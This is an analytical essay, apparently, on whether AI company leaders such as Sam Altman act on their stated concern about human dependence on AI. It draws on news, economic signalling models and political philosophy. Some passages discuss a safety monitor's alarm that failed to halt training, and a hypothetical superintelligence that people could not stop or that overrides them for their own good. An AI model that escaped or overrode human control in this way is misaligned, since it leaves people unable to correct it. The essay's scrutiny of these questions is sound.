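# Do AI leaders act on their stated concern about human dependence on AI? The criticism of November 2026

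## What Sam Altman said and how the critics answered

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 16 November 2026, at the news outlet Semafor's "Silicon Valley and the World" conference in Palo Alto, California, he acknowledged that people fear becoming dependents of AI systems built to look after them. Six days later the Sri Lanka Guardian, an online publication, ran an article questioning whether such worries affect companies' decisions when the heads of AI companies voice them. Other writers put similar questions to Altman before and after the article.

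Much of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. Companies work towards it by building frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. One worry is a handover, the transfer of major social decisions from people to AI. People might choose a handover because AI seemed to govern better, or they might drift into one without anybody deciding on it. A person depends on an AI system when she needs it for some good, such as income or care, that she could not readily get otherwise. This can be true whether or not the system governs anyone, so dependence is separate from a handover.

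Some people inside AI companies already expect humanity to hand over control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who thought that humanity would end up permanently ruled by an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He did not prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before publishing the essay on 11 November, and found that many people there considered rule by a benevolent AI one of the better possible futures. One unnamed employee and three weeks of conversation are weak evidence of how common the view is, but Altman himself described Silicon Valley similarly a week later. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser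 on AI, have also written essays on the subject.

### The remark at the Semafor conference

Semafor's Reed Albergotti interviewed Altman at the event, and much of the conversation was about business. *‘Heroes have flaws’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman would not say whether Jensen Huang should return to the chipmaker Nvidia. When Albergotti asked about the roughly $105 billion that he said Nvidia had guaranteed for OpenAI's data centre in Ohio, Altman answered that people still trusted Nvidia's guarantees. Altman also said that OpenAI would sell shares to the public at some point, and that he was not worried that Anthropic, the rival company that makes the chatbot Claude, would absorb investors' money with its own listing that week. Constantin's summary of the other topics mentions memory chips and self-improving AI but not dependence.

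Altman's remark about dependence is available only as a paraphrase in the Sri Lanka Guardian. The paraphrase can establish that he raised the subject, but his exact words would matter. He may have been reporting that people are afraid, without taking a view on whether they are right, or he may have been agreeing with them. The paraphrase supports the first reading and leaves the second open, so anyone who wants to know what Altman himself thinks has to look at his other statements.

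### His statements on human control

About two weeks before the conference, Altman had posted a statement about superintelligence on X. The Indian news agency ANI reported it on 4 November, and Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) quotes its main points. He wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". He added that OpenAI opposed a future in which people merely perform the tasks that AI systems consider worth rewarding.

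The clause about constraining progress goes further than the rest. Nearly everyone in the industry can agree that people should stay in control, but Altman also said that control should take priority when it conflicts with progress. A company that followed this rule would eventually build something less capable than it could have, or build it later, and outsiders could in principle observe that. However, the word "ultimately" leaves the timing open, so a company could honour the statement for years without changing its plans, as long as it judged that the conflict had not yet arrived.

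Altman had been moving towards this position since September. ANI recalls in webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that month for the industry to slow down, arguing that AI models' abilities could outrun researchers' capacity to understand and control them. Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and said he favoured letting outside assessors examine the companies' models for safety. He then told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train an AI system unless they could make a strong case that it would remain under human control. This test is stricter and more definite than the one in the November post, because it applies before training starts and puts the burden of proof on the developer.

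On 18 November, two days after the Semafor event, Altman discussed the subject again in an interview with the New York Times. According to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea". He thought this could happen by accident as well as by design, and said that people in Silicon Valley increasingly consider or even advocate it. Only the phrase "terrible idea" is Altman's wording; the rest is EconoTimes' paraphrase.

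He also told the Times that he and Brockman differ over the risks and the steps needed to prevent a loss of human control, but that they discuss these differences and work towards a shared position. This is perhaps the most informative part of the interview for comparing OpenAI's statements with its conduct, because two people can reject a handover with equal conviction and still disagree about whether to delay a model if one thinks the danger is remote and the other thinks it is close. Outsiders can therefore infer little about what OpenAI's leaders will do in a particular case from their opposition to a handover.

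### Whether Altman shares the fear he described

Sharing a fear, rather than just noticing it in others, requires thinking that the outcome would be bad and that it might happen. Altman meets both conditions on the loss of control to AI, since he called a handover a terrible idea and said it could happen by accident. He had made similar remarks on 3 September in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), saying that "people should run the future, not AI" and that, with models becoming superhuman in many of their capabilities, "caution, care is extremely warranted".

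In August Altman also told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI while everyone else lost their say. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands*, he worried too that AI might escape human control, and thought that fear of this could itself help to concentrate power, presumably because frightened societies would want to leave the technology to a few trusted hands. In *Our principles*, a statement on OpenAI's website, Altman writes that either a small handful of companies will use and control superintelligence or people will hold power in a decentralised way, which he considers much better. He told Axios that OpenAI did not want to be the only company or to "suck up all value".

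Altman's plainest endorsement of a public fear came in mid-September at Dreamforce, the yearly conference of the software company Salesforce. Constantin (2026), in *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*, reports that he called fears about AI power justified. He was agreeing with the fear, not just reporting that people felt it. But "AI power" is broad enough to include both machines that escape human control and companies that become too powerful.

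None of these statements addresses the fear that Altman described at the Semafor conference, which is about people whom AI systems provide for, perhaps generously, and who could not manage without them. That could happen even under a human government that had never ceded a decision to a machine. The November post comes closest, since it describes people doing only the tasks that AI systems choose to reward. Those people would depend on AI for their living, but they would still be working, and the post's objection is that machines would set the terms.

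Altman would presumably dislike this outcome too. He told Axios that people need to be "at the center of the economy", and a population of dependents would hardly be there. But this is an inference from what he said about related subjects. His public statements from August to November suggest that he shares the fears of losing control and of concentrated power. He has acknowledged the fear of dependence, but has not clearly said that he shares it. Critics who treat the three fears as one, and then accuse him of ignoring it, attribute to him a worry he may not have expressed.

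### The critics' answers

One of the earliest replies, *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem* (O'Shei, 2026), appeared within a day or so of the post on X and called Altman's position incoherent. O'Shei, who teaches mobile app development at Université Paris 8, objected to the premise that anyone could build superintelligence and keep control of it. He also thought that the future Altman warned against had already come. In many industries, he argued, the rewards go to whoever uses AI most and best. Software developers who refuse AI coding tools will do worse on every measure of performance than colleagues who use them, lose promotions to those colleagues, and end up without a job.

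Altman said that the need for control should limit progress. A person who doubted that anyone could control a superintelligence could accept that rule and conclude that nobody should build one, so the charge of incoherence is not quite right. O'Shei's point about work is better. Employers do the hiring and firing in his example, so no machine has taken charge, but a developer who cannot decline a tool without losing her income already depends on it. A promise about who controls superintelligence might give little comfort to someone like her, whose problem is an ordinary competitive labour market.

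O'Shei also accused Altman of saying one thing and doing another, an accusation the Sri Lanka Guardian later took up. O'Shei wrote that Altman professes to value human agency while OpenAI encourages people to use its products as much as possible, but cited no figures or company documents for this. The Washington Post had raised a related doubt about pace. Webindia123 notes that the Post's reporters found that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading companies kept releasing advanced models after the public calls to slow down.

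Altman had partly answered this before anyone asked. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published on 15 September, he maintained that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. At Dreamforce he added that safety should not depend on what rivals do. These remarks can't show that OpenAI behaves this way, but they make it harder for the company to defend a hasty release by pointing to its competitors.

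The Sri Lanka Guardian's article, published on 22 November, opens by charging that the concern AI leaders express about human dependence does not affect their companies' decisions. It then describes the Semafor conference, including the paraphrase of Altman's remark, and gives some investment figures. Iconiq, a San Francisco investment firm with many clients among technology founders, puts 80% of its investments into AI, and 90% of that share goes to companies in and around San Francisco. About 72% of everything Iconiq invests therefore goes into AI in a single metropolitan region. The writer concludes that the underlying problem is trust.

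The article warrants some caution because it is unsigned and paraphrases Altman where his exact words would help most. Readers can't tell who wrote it or whether the writer heard him speak. The Iconiq figures describe one investor's portfolio. They are good evidence that a great deal of capital has gathered in one place, and they help explain why people elsewhere, such as in Sri Lanka, might feel that others are deciding their future. But they are not direct evidence of whether Altman's worries influenced any decision at OpenAI, which Iconiq does not run.

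The conclusion about trust holds up better than the figures because it does not require Altman to be insincere. Outsiders cannot tell whether a chief executive's concern is sincere, since a calculating leader might use the same words. If that is the problem, more statements from Altman will not solve it. People would need to see decisions that a company indifferent to the danger would have had no reason to make.

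The writer could not have considered the most relevant such step, because it came eight days after the article. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. That proposal also drew criticism. On 1 December, Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and wrote of the pace of AI, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The joke is a little unfair, since Altman can slow OpenAI but not its rivals, and he had proposed limits as well as voicing a worry. But he had also said in September that OpenAI's safety should not wait on what its rivals do.

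## The argument that stated concern does not shape company decisions

Landymore's joke that Altman could do something about the pace of AI relies on an argument that he and most other critics leave unstated. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leaders of AI companies have voiced concern that people will become dependent on AI.
2. If this concern shapes the companies' decisions, some of those decisions would have gone differently without it.
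3. Commercial and strategic aims explain the companies' decisions.
4. Therefore, the concern does not shape those decisions.

The second premise contains a counterfactual test of whether a decision would have been different without the stated concern. If a company drops a profitable feature because its managers worry that users will depend on it too much, the concern has shaped that decision. However sincere the managers are, their concern has made no difference if they hold meetings about it and then release the feature on the same day and in the same form as they would have without the concern.

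The conclusion that stated concern does not shape company decisions follows only if commercial and strategic aims explain those decisions completely. An opinion piece at Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, asserts that competition, private ownership and profit drive what the companies do. That is surely true of much of what they do, but a company may sell a chatbot because it wants revenue and also set some of the chatbot's limits because it is concerned about dependence. To defend the conclusion as it stands, a critic has to show that such concern contributed to none of the decisions, because one clear exception would refute it.

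The Sri Lanka Guardian opened with the claim that stated concern does not shape company decisions, but its closing point about trust supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown that it does. The weaker claim is much easier to defend, because it requires only that the public evidence would look about the same if the companies did not care.

The weaker conclusion does not settle who should produce better evidence. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a newsletter column from April 2026, observes that AI companies ask the public to trust them with a technology they think could end in disaster. That is one reason to put the burden of producing it on the companies. A practical reason is that only they have records of what they considered and rejected.

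### Three versions of the criticism

Ruth Umoh, Fortune's leadership editor, wrote *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* in September, just after the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. The article borrows the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, which is leaving an institution you think is going astray, and voice, which is staying and trying to change it. Umoh argued that a chief executive faces a different choice, whether to slow the company down, and that at some point a warning has to lead to a decision about what the company will do differently.

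Umoh's demand is the counterfactual test in everyday language, but she did not say that the companies had failed it. She described Altman as still working out where that point lies and who should set the limits. She was therefore challenging the companies, and an answer to her has to consider what they did after September.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and longstanding critic of the industry, makes a different objection in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (2026), charging that AI companies profess respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the people's consent. This objection would apply even if concern about dependence decided every product launch at OpenAI, because the public would still have had no part in the choice.

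Some evidence suggests that the public would choose differently. In September, Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll of more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. The bill was supported by 68% of them, including 63% of Republicans, and opposed by 25%. People may give little thought to a pollster's description of a bill, and many of these voters presumably use chatbots by choice. Still, the margin is large enough that a company could not easily claim the public has agreed to its plans for superintelligence.

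David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He helped draft the company's preparedness framework, its policy for handling severe risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October. He thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and he singled out what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the practice of releasing a system and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

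新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese-language account of the essay, gives more of Robinson's reasoning. He argued that iterative deployment is bound to produce occasional failures, and that these grow as the systems become more powerful. In one case a monitor raised an alarm about a model, but the system did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns. Staff were so rushed that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes, and he concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside.

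In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". If that is accurate, those pauses would refute the strong conclusion, at least for safety in general.

Robinson's essay is valuable because it describes how a company could sincerely hold a concern, write it into official policy, and still do little about it because people have another launch to prepare. However, he is one former employee, and colleagues who stayed may remember the same years differently. His own career also counts against the conclusion that stated concern does not shape decisions, since an indifferent company might have skipped the work that went into the framework and the 12 reports. His complaint that OpenAI takes too little care is about the failure of safety controls,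 so it does not show whether anyone there ever changed a decision because users might become dependent.

### Acknowledging a concern and holding it

The first premise is weak in Altman's case, since he has acknowledged the fear of dependence without clearly sharing it. He has a much longer record of warning about other dangers. Platformer notes that in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at his house, he wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

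He has also kept some distance from researchers who study these dangers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he told the New Yorker that so many safety researchers had left OpenAI because "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety. He may have meant that he shares their worry but dislikes their methods, or that he thinks the worry is overdone. Either way, it is hard to tell which fears he holds from his general statement that fear is justified.

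Critics can answer that the head of an AI company has reason to respond to a widespread fear of AI whether or not he shares it. In the same way, a landlord who knows his tenants are afraid of a fire ought to check the wiring even if he thinks the building is safe.

This answer works, but critics who rely on it can accuse Altman only of neglecting other people's fear, and not of acting against his own belief.

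### What talk can reveal

Concern about dependence can also shape decisions in ways outsiders don't see. A manager who worries about it might reject a proposal at the first meeting, and nobody else would learn that the proposal had existed. Outsiders mostly see the plans that survived, so they will tend to underestimate how much the concern matters. Critics can reply that a company where nobody rejected proposals for this reason would look the same from outside, and that a company that wants credit for its restraint could publish examples.

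Economists have a well-developed theory of this problem, in which one party knows something that another can only infer. They use the term cheap talk for statements that have no direct consequences for the speaker and that the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who has private information and a receiver whose response affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither party could do better by acting differently, the sender reveals only a range within which the truth lies. Communication can be more informative when the two parties want more similar things.

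An invented example shows why. Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the company knows it. The public wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants, and the company wants them 0.1 less strict. If the public believed whatever exact figure the company gave, the company would understate the danger, so the public can't rely on exact figures. But the company can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The public then sets the strictness of the rules at the middle of the range it is told, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above".

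At a danger of exactly 0.7, the company would like rules of 0.6, which is equally far from the stricter and the laxer rules. It prefers the stricter rules when the danger is greater and the laxer ones when the danger is smaller, so it has no reason to lie in either case. If the company wanted rules 0.25 less strict than the public did, no dividing line would work and its statements would convey nothing. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the parties' interests coincide, but talk is no better than babbling when their interests are directly opposed.

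Altman's statements can be informative even if they don't commit OpenAI to anything, but how informative depends on what OpenAI wants its listeners to do. A company that mainly wants light regulation has a motive to play danger down, so a warning from it deserves some belief. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that the companies have a motive to warn, because warnings let the builders of AI pose as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and concentrated authority. Another opinion piece at Common Dreams says more bluntly that the companies have "monetized" the fear.

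If O'Sullivan is right, frightening statements serve a company's interests, and listeners should discount them. His account of investment is plausible, since a technology that could transform the world sounds worth funding. His account fits regulation less well, because fear of AI has also produced popular support for a ban on superintelligence, and a ban would be ruinous for a company trying to build it. The companies probably gain from some kinds of alarm and lose from others, and outsiders can't easily tell which effect is larger.

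In practice, a chief executive can also face consequences for saying things he doesn't act on. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty, at one end of a continuum, and information that a speaker can withhold but not falsify at the other. Altman's statements fall somewhere between. He could lose staff and customers if his conduct openly contradicted them, and a contradiction would be easier to spot if the promise were more definite. His statement to the United Nations about what developers must show before training a system therefore commits him to more than his remark that people fear dependence.

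### What costly acts can reveal

An action can reveal a quality that talk cannot, provided the action is harder for people who lack that quality. Michael Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which concerns employers who can see an applicant's education but not her productivity. In his simplest example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and unproductive workers are worth 1. An amount y of schooling costs an unproductive worker y and a productive worker half as much.

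Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling and 1 to everybody else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's wage by 1. Each unit of schooling costs an unproductive worker 1, so she will not meet a requirement above 1. It costs a productive worker half as much, so she will meet any requirement below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers correctly, even though schooling teaches them nothing useful in this model.

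A costly signal of concern works in the same way. It is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not find it worth the price. Imagine two AI companies that would each lose 6 in revenue by pausing their work for some months. The insincere company bears the full cost of 6. The sincere company cares about the danger and values the reduction in risk at 4, so the pause costs it only 2 on balance. (All these numbers are invented.) A company that pauses also gains in reputation, and the size of the gain determines what observers can learn:

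| Reputational gain from pausing | Sincere company (cost 2) | Insincere company (cost 6) | What observers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loses 1, so does not pause | Loses 5, so does not pause | Nothing |
| 4 | Gains 2, so pauses | Loses 2, so does not pause | Which company is sincere |
| 7 | Gains 5, so pauses | Gains 1, so pauses | Nothing |

The companies choose differently when the gain is between 2 and 6. The pause lasts equally long and costs the same revenue in every row, so observers cannot tell from the size of the sacrifice alone whether to be impressed. Critics and admirers both have reason for caution, since a sincere company may decline to pause when it gets too little in return (top row), and an insincere one may pause when it gets enough (bottom row).

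The example also connects costly signals with the counterfactual test. With a gain of 4, the sincere company pauses only because it is concerned. Without the concern, pausing would cost it 6 instead of 2, and it would carry on. With a gain of 7, it would pause even without the concern, so its concern doesn't change the decision, though it is just as sincere.

The table treats the reputational gain as fixed, but in practice the public might grow suspicious if every company paused. Suppose that half of all companies are sincere, and that a company earns the full gain of 7 only if observers are certain of its sincerity, with proportionately less if they have doubts. If every insincere company paused, observers would put the chance of sincerity at one half, and the gain would fall to 3.5, less than the cost of 6. If no insincere company paused, the gain would be 7, and each would have a reason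 to pause. The gain equals the cost when one in six insincere companies pauses. Observers who see a pause then raise their estimate of the chance of sincerity from one half to six sevenths. A suspicious public therefore learns something from a pause even when the rewards are high, though it never becomes certain.

Outsiders do not know the real values of these numbers. *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on how governments and companies can show their intentions about AI, warns that costly signals can be noisy and can confuse some audiences. Investors may see a pause as a technical failure while customers see it as prudence. Observers can still roughly judge whether a decision looks more like the middle row or the bottom one, mainly by asking who rewarded the company for it.

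### When safety also pays

Commercial aims and concern for people often lead to the same decision. Business customers may prefer a careful supplier, and a scandal costs money. In an April 2026 memo to staff, reported by Platformer, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and control by an elite, and predicted that OpenAI's positive message would win. She had an obvious interest in belittling a competitor, but her memo suggests that at least one senior executive saw talk of danger as part of the competition for customers.

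This overlap weakens the claim that commercial aims explain everything, because a decision that was both profitable and cautious may have been made partly out of caution. The critics reply that such a decision cannot show that caution played a part, so people should look at cases where the two aims conflict.

Altman wrote in April that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. A column in Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, compares this statement with OpenAI's lobbying. The company lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for frontier AI companies, and lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability when its models cause serious harm, as long as it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

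This is perhaps the critics' most damaging evidence against OpenAI, because it concerns choices the company made when living up to its leader's words would have been expensive. It is not proof, because a company can favour regulation in general and think a particular bill badly written, and lobbying is part of democratic politics, as the column concedes. The disputes were also mainly about safety standards and liability, so they are direct evidence of how OpenAI treats outside control of its business, but only indirect evidence of how it treats the prospect of people becoming dependent on its products.

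### Restraint in a race

A leader who fears what AI might do could also keep building it because stopping alone would achieve little. If one company pauses and its rivals do not, it loses revenue and influence, and a rival builds the dangerous system almost as soon. Leaders who reason like this tend to ask for joint limits. Amodei's September proposal for limits depended on coordination across the industry, which Umoh took as an admission that concern for safety conflicts with commercial and geopolitical competition. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman, in a blog post of 30 November, likewise asked the labs to agree on limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up. In the same post they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as Landymore noted.

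Because of the race, a sincere person could keep building just as an insincere one would, so continued building does not prove bad faith. But companies that cite the race as their reason for continuing are admitting, perhaps without meaning to, that their concern did not change the decision to keep building, which is what the critics said. Companies and critics still disagree about blame and about whether the concern had effects elsewhere, such as in efforts to reach an agreement.

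Calling for agreement commits a company to little unless it also gives something up, perhaps by letting outsiders inspect its work or by naming conditions under which it would stop. Altman has also weakened this defence by saying that safety should not depend on what rivals do. The race mainly affects how fast companies build more capable models, so it is a weaker excuse for a design choice that makes a chatbot harder to stop using, although companies also face pressure to compete for users.

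A company's failure to act on a warning does not make the warning false. Platformer argued that chief executives had been honest when they predicted new risks, citing the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find unknown flaws in decades-old software. Critics who accept the warnings can use this evidence against the companies, since ignoring a danger is worse if the danger is real. O'Sullivan cannot do so as easily, because he regards superintelligence as theoretical and thinks it distracts governments from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. The interests of those giving the warnings are a good reason to check their claims about superintelligence, but not evidence that the claims are wrong.

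### Four questions to put to a decision

Companies cite some of their decisions as proof of their concern, and critics cite others as proof of indifference. Four questions help readers judge what any of these decisions can show.

1. Did the decision follow the concern? A policy that a company adopted before its leaders began to worry cannot be a result of the worry. The date of a public statement is only a rough guide here, because people may have discussed the problem privately for years.

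2. Did it cost something? The relevant cost is what remains after subtracting the benefits, including praise, customers and goodwill from regulators. A free gesture might be sincere, but an indifferent company could make it just as easily.

3. Would it have happened anyway? A delay that a shortage of chips or a technical fault would have forced on the company says nothing about its motives, even if the delay was expensive. Internal documents and testimony from staff are the best evidence on this, and comparisons with rivals in a similar position can help.

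4. Was it aimed at dependence or at another risk? When Anthropic postponed training a model in November, Amodei's main reasons, as Landymore reports them, were to guard the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, that is, how reliably it acts as people intend. A decision like that could be prompt, costly and wholly due to concern, and the resulting model could still be one that people find it hard to live without.

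## What it means to depend on an AI that looks after people

A model that people find hard to live without is not necessarily bad for them. People also find it hard to live without running water, and few object to that alone. To judge whether the fear Altman described is reasonable, we need to know what dependence is and when it harms or wrongs someone.

The harder it would be for a person to get the same benefit elsewhere, the more she depends on whoever provides it. She is hardly dependent if she could arrange a replacement in an afternoon, and very dependent if it would take two years of retraining or more money than she has. Her dependence can also grow without any change in the helper, as when one of a village's two doctors retires and the patients depend much more on the other.

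Reliance is weaker than dependence. A driver relies on satellite navigation when she follows it without checking, but she doesn't depend on it if she has a map and can read it. Trust is an attitude, roughly confidence that the helper will do what one is counting on. A prisoner depends on his guards for food even if he doesn't trust them, and a man may trust his neighbour with a spare key he will never need. Surveys of trust in AI are therefore weak evidence of whether people depend on it.

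A person is dominated when another person or group has the power to interfere in their life at will, even if they never use it. A secret police force, for example, dominates people who don't depend on it for anything. Dependence often leads to domination, because whoever supplies something vital can threaten to stop, but laws or competition can remove that threat without reducing the need.

### Income, decisions, skills and company

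A person depends on AI for income when AI systems produce or hand out what she lives on and she has no wage, savings, land or shares that would support her if the payments stopped. A law that guarantees the payments makes her dependence much safer but does not end it.

Much of the industry's recent argument about human control concerns depending on AI to make decisions. In February Amodei told the New York Times that people would want to turn the choice over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). People who share this view compare it with self-driving cars, saying it makes sense to drive less once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even where AI would decide better, and Anthropic told Mills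 that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Someone escapes this kind of dependence if she can get a good enough judgement elsewhere and act on it. A formal right to overrule an AI may not be enough. A hospital might let its doctors reject an AI's diagnosis, but if the AI is right far more often than they are and nobody can follow its reasoning, a doctor who rejects its diagnosis is taking a risk with her patient's health. That risk grows as the AI improves.

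Using AI in place of a skill can itself create dependence. An office worker who lets AI write all her letters for ten years may find that she can no longer write a good one. She avoids this dependence if she keeps the skill or could recover it before she needs it. Many skills only need to be kept by other people. Hardly anyone can set a broken bone, which is harmless as long as there are enough surgeons. But a society can lose a skill altogether because each of its members sensibly gave it up, and such losses can add to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small ways.

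A person depends on a chatbot for emotional support when she needs it for comfort or company and has nobody else to turn to. To escape that dependence, she needs other people in her life. Switching to a rival company's chatbot would free her from the first company, but she would still have nobody else to turn to. In Berruezo's interview *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026), Ball, who now leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, suggests that "perhaps it becomes a luxury to interact with another human being". Human company would then still be an alternative to the chatbot, but only for people who could afford it.

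A remedy for one kind of dependence may do nothing for the others. For example, a generous state income won't give a lonely person friends, and someone who has many friends may still be unable to do their job without AI.

### Why kindness may not be enough

Immanuel Kant, in *Theory and Practice* (1793), described a government that treats its subjects as a father treats his children. The subjects would have to rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness for wanting them to be happy at all. Kant called this "the greatest conceivable despotism", even though the ruler means well. People have different ideas of happiness, and he thought each person was entitled to pursue her own as long as she left others the same freedom. A ruler who imposes happiness on her violates that right even if he is right about what would make her happy.

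Kant accepted that the poor depend on the rich and that labourers serve employers, provided that all of them are equal before the law and can use it against each other on the same terms. He ruled out any arrangement that leaves a person with duties and no rights. He argued that nobody could enter one even by agreement, because the contract would take away her right to make contracts and so cancel itself. Nobody could become "like a domestic animal", even with a guarantee against being maimed or killed. If he was right, consent could not make permanent rule by a benevolent AI legitimate, at least if that rule left people without rights.

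Kant's argument is about compulsion, so it does not apply to a chatbot that people are free to ignore. His views on voting are also hard to reconcile with it. He held that to vote, a citizen must be his own master and support himself from his own property, trade or skill, which excluded servants, shop assistants and labourers. He also excluded women. A wig-maker qualified because he sold a product, but a barber did not. Taken literally, this rule would deny the vote to a whole population living on income from AI, when they most needed it. Kant admitted that it was hard to say who counts as his own master, and democracies have since largely dropped such tests.

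Alexis de Tocqueville comes closer to describing a service that nobody has to use in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He imagined a democratic people living under "an immense and tutelary power" that is mild and provides for everything. It arranges their pleasures, manages their main concerns and seldom forces anyone to act. He wrote that it would resemble a parent's authority if it aimed to prepare people for adulthood, but it keeps them in "perpetual childhood". He expected them to make fewer and fewer decisions for themselves and in time to lose the ability.

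Tocqueville did not think elections would solve this. He expected citizens to console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians, and to leave their dependence only long enough to vote. He thought an elected guardian far better than an unaccountable one, but he doubted that people who had stopped running their own affairs could choose well. He was also inclined to think freedom more necessary in small matters than in great ones, because people face small restrictions every day and get used to giving in. An AI assistant that picks someone's meals, drafts her replies and plans her evenings would be making small decisions of this kind.

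This is a prediction about psychology, and so far it looks too gloomy. Many democracies have built pension systems and public health services since 1840, and their citizens still regularly vote governments out. Tocqueville could answer that these states left people to manage most of their daily lives, whereas AI could take over far more, including writing their letters. Finding out whether that would weaken people's judgement requires evidence, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

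The philosopher Philip Pettit has an objection that would hold even if people kept all their abilities. In *Republicanism* (1997) he wrote that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. Domination depends on what the powerful party could do, so a slave whose good-natured master never gives an order is still dominated, and has to hope that the good nature lasts. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) illustrates the idea with a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

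In Pettit's theory, power is compatible with freedom if people can effectively contest it. A tax inspector interferes with people's lives, but they can appeal against her decision and vote out the government that employs her. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence that is well disposed towards people. Even if it asked them what they wanted and listened to the answers, they would still need to be able to stop it when it failed to convince them, and writers on superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any such attempt. Sparrow concludes that people would live at its mercy even if it never wished to harm them. They would be free only if it *could not* act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a machine. He also expects a practical drawback, since people in this position would have reason to flatter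 the AI, much as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them.

Luck replies that this reasoning proves too much, because a perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's life and nobody could overthrow God. A person who accepts Sparrow's argument ought therefore to hope that God does not exist. Luck then compares two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy alien civilisations. In one, the AI cannot act against people's interests, and the aliens die. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck considers the second future better, although the people in it are less free, and infers that people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone could still stop them for the right reasons. Few people object to parents having this kind of power over their children.

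The alien example supports less than Luck takes from it. The AI in it protects third parties, and Kant also thought that the law may stop people from infringing others' freedom. An AI that looks after people might override them for their own good, which is harder to justify. It would also be hard to know whether such an AI was good. God is good by definition in Luck's comparison, but people would have to judge an AI's goodness from its behaviour while it understood far more than they did. Luck does not claim to have solved this problem, and is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

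### Dependence as a normal part of life

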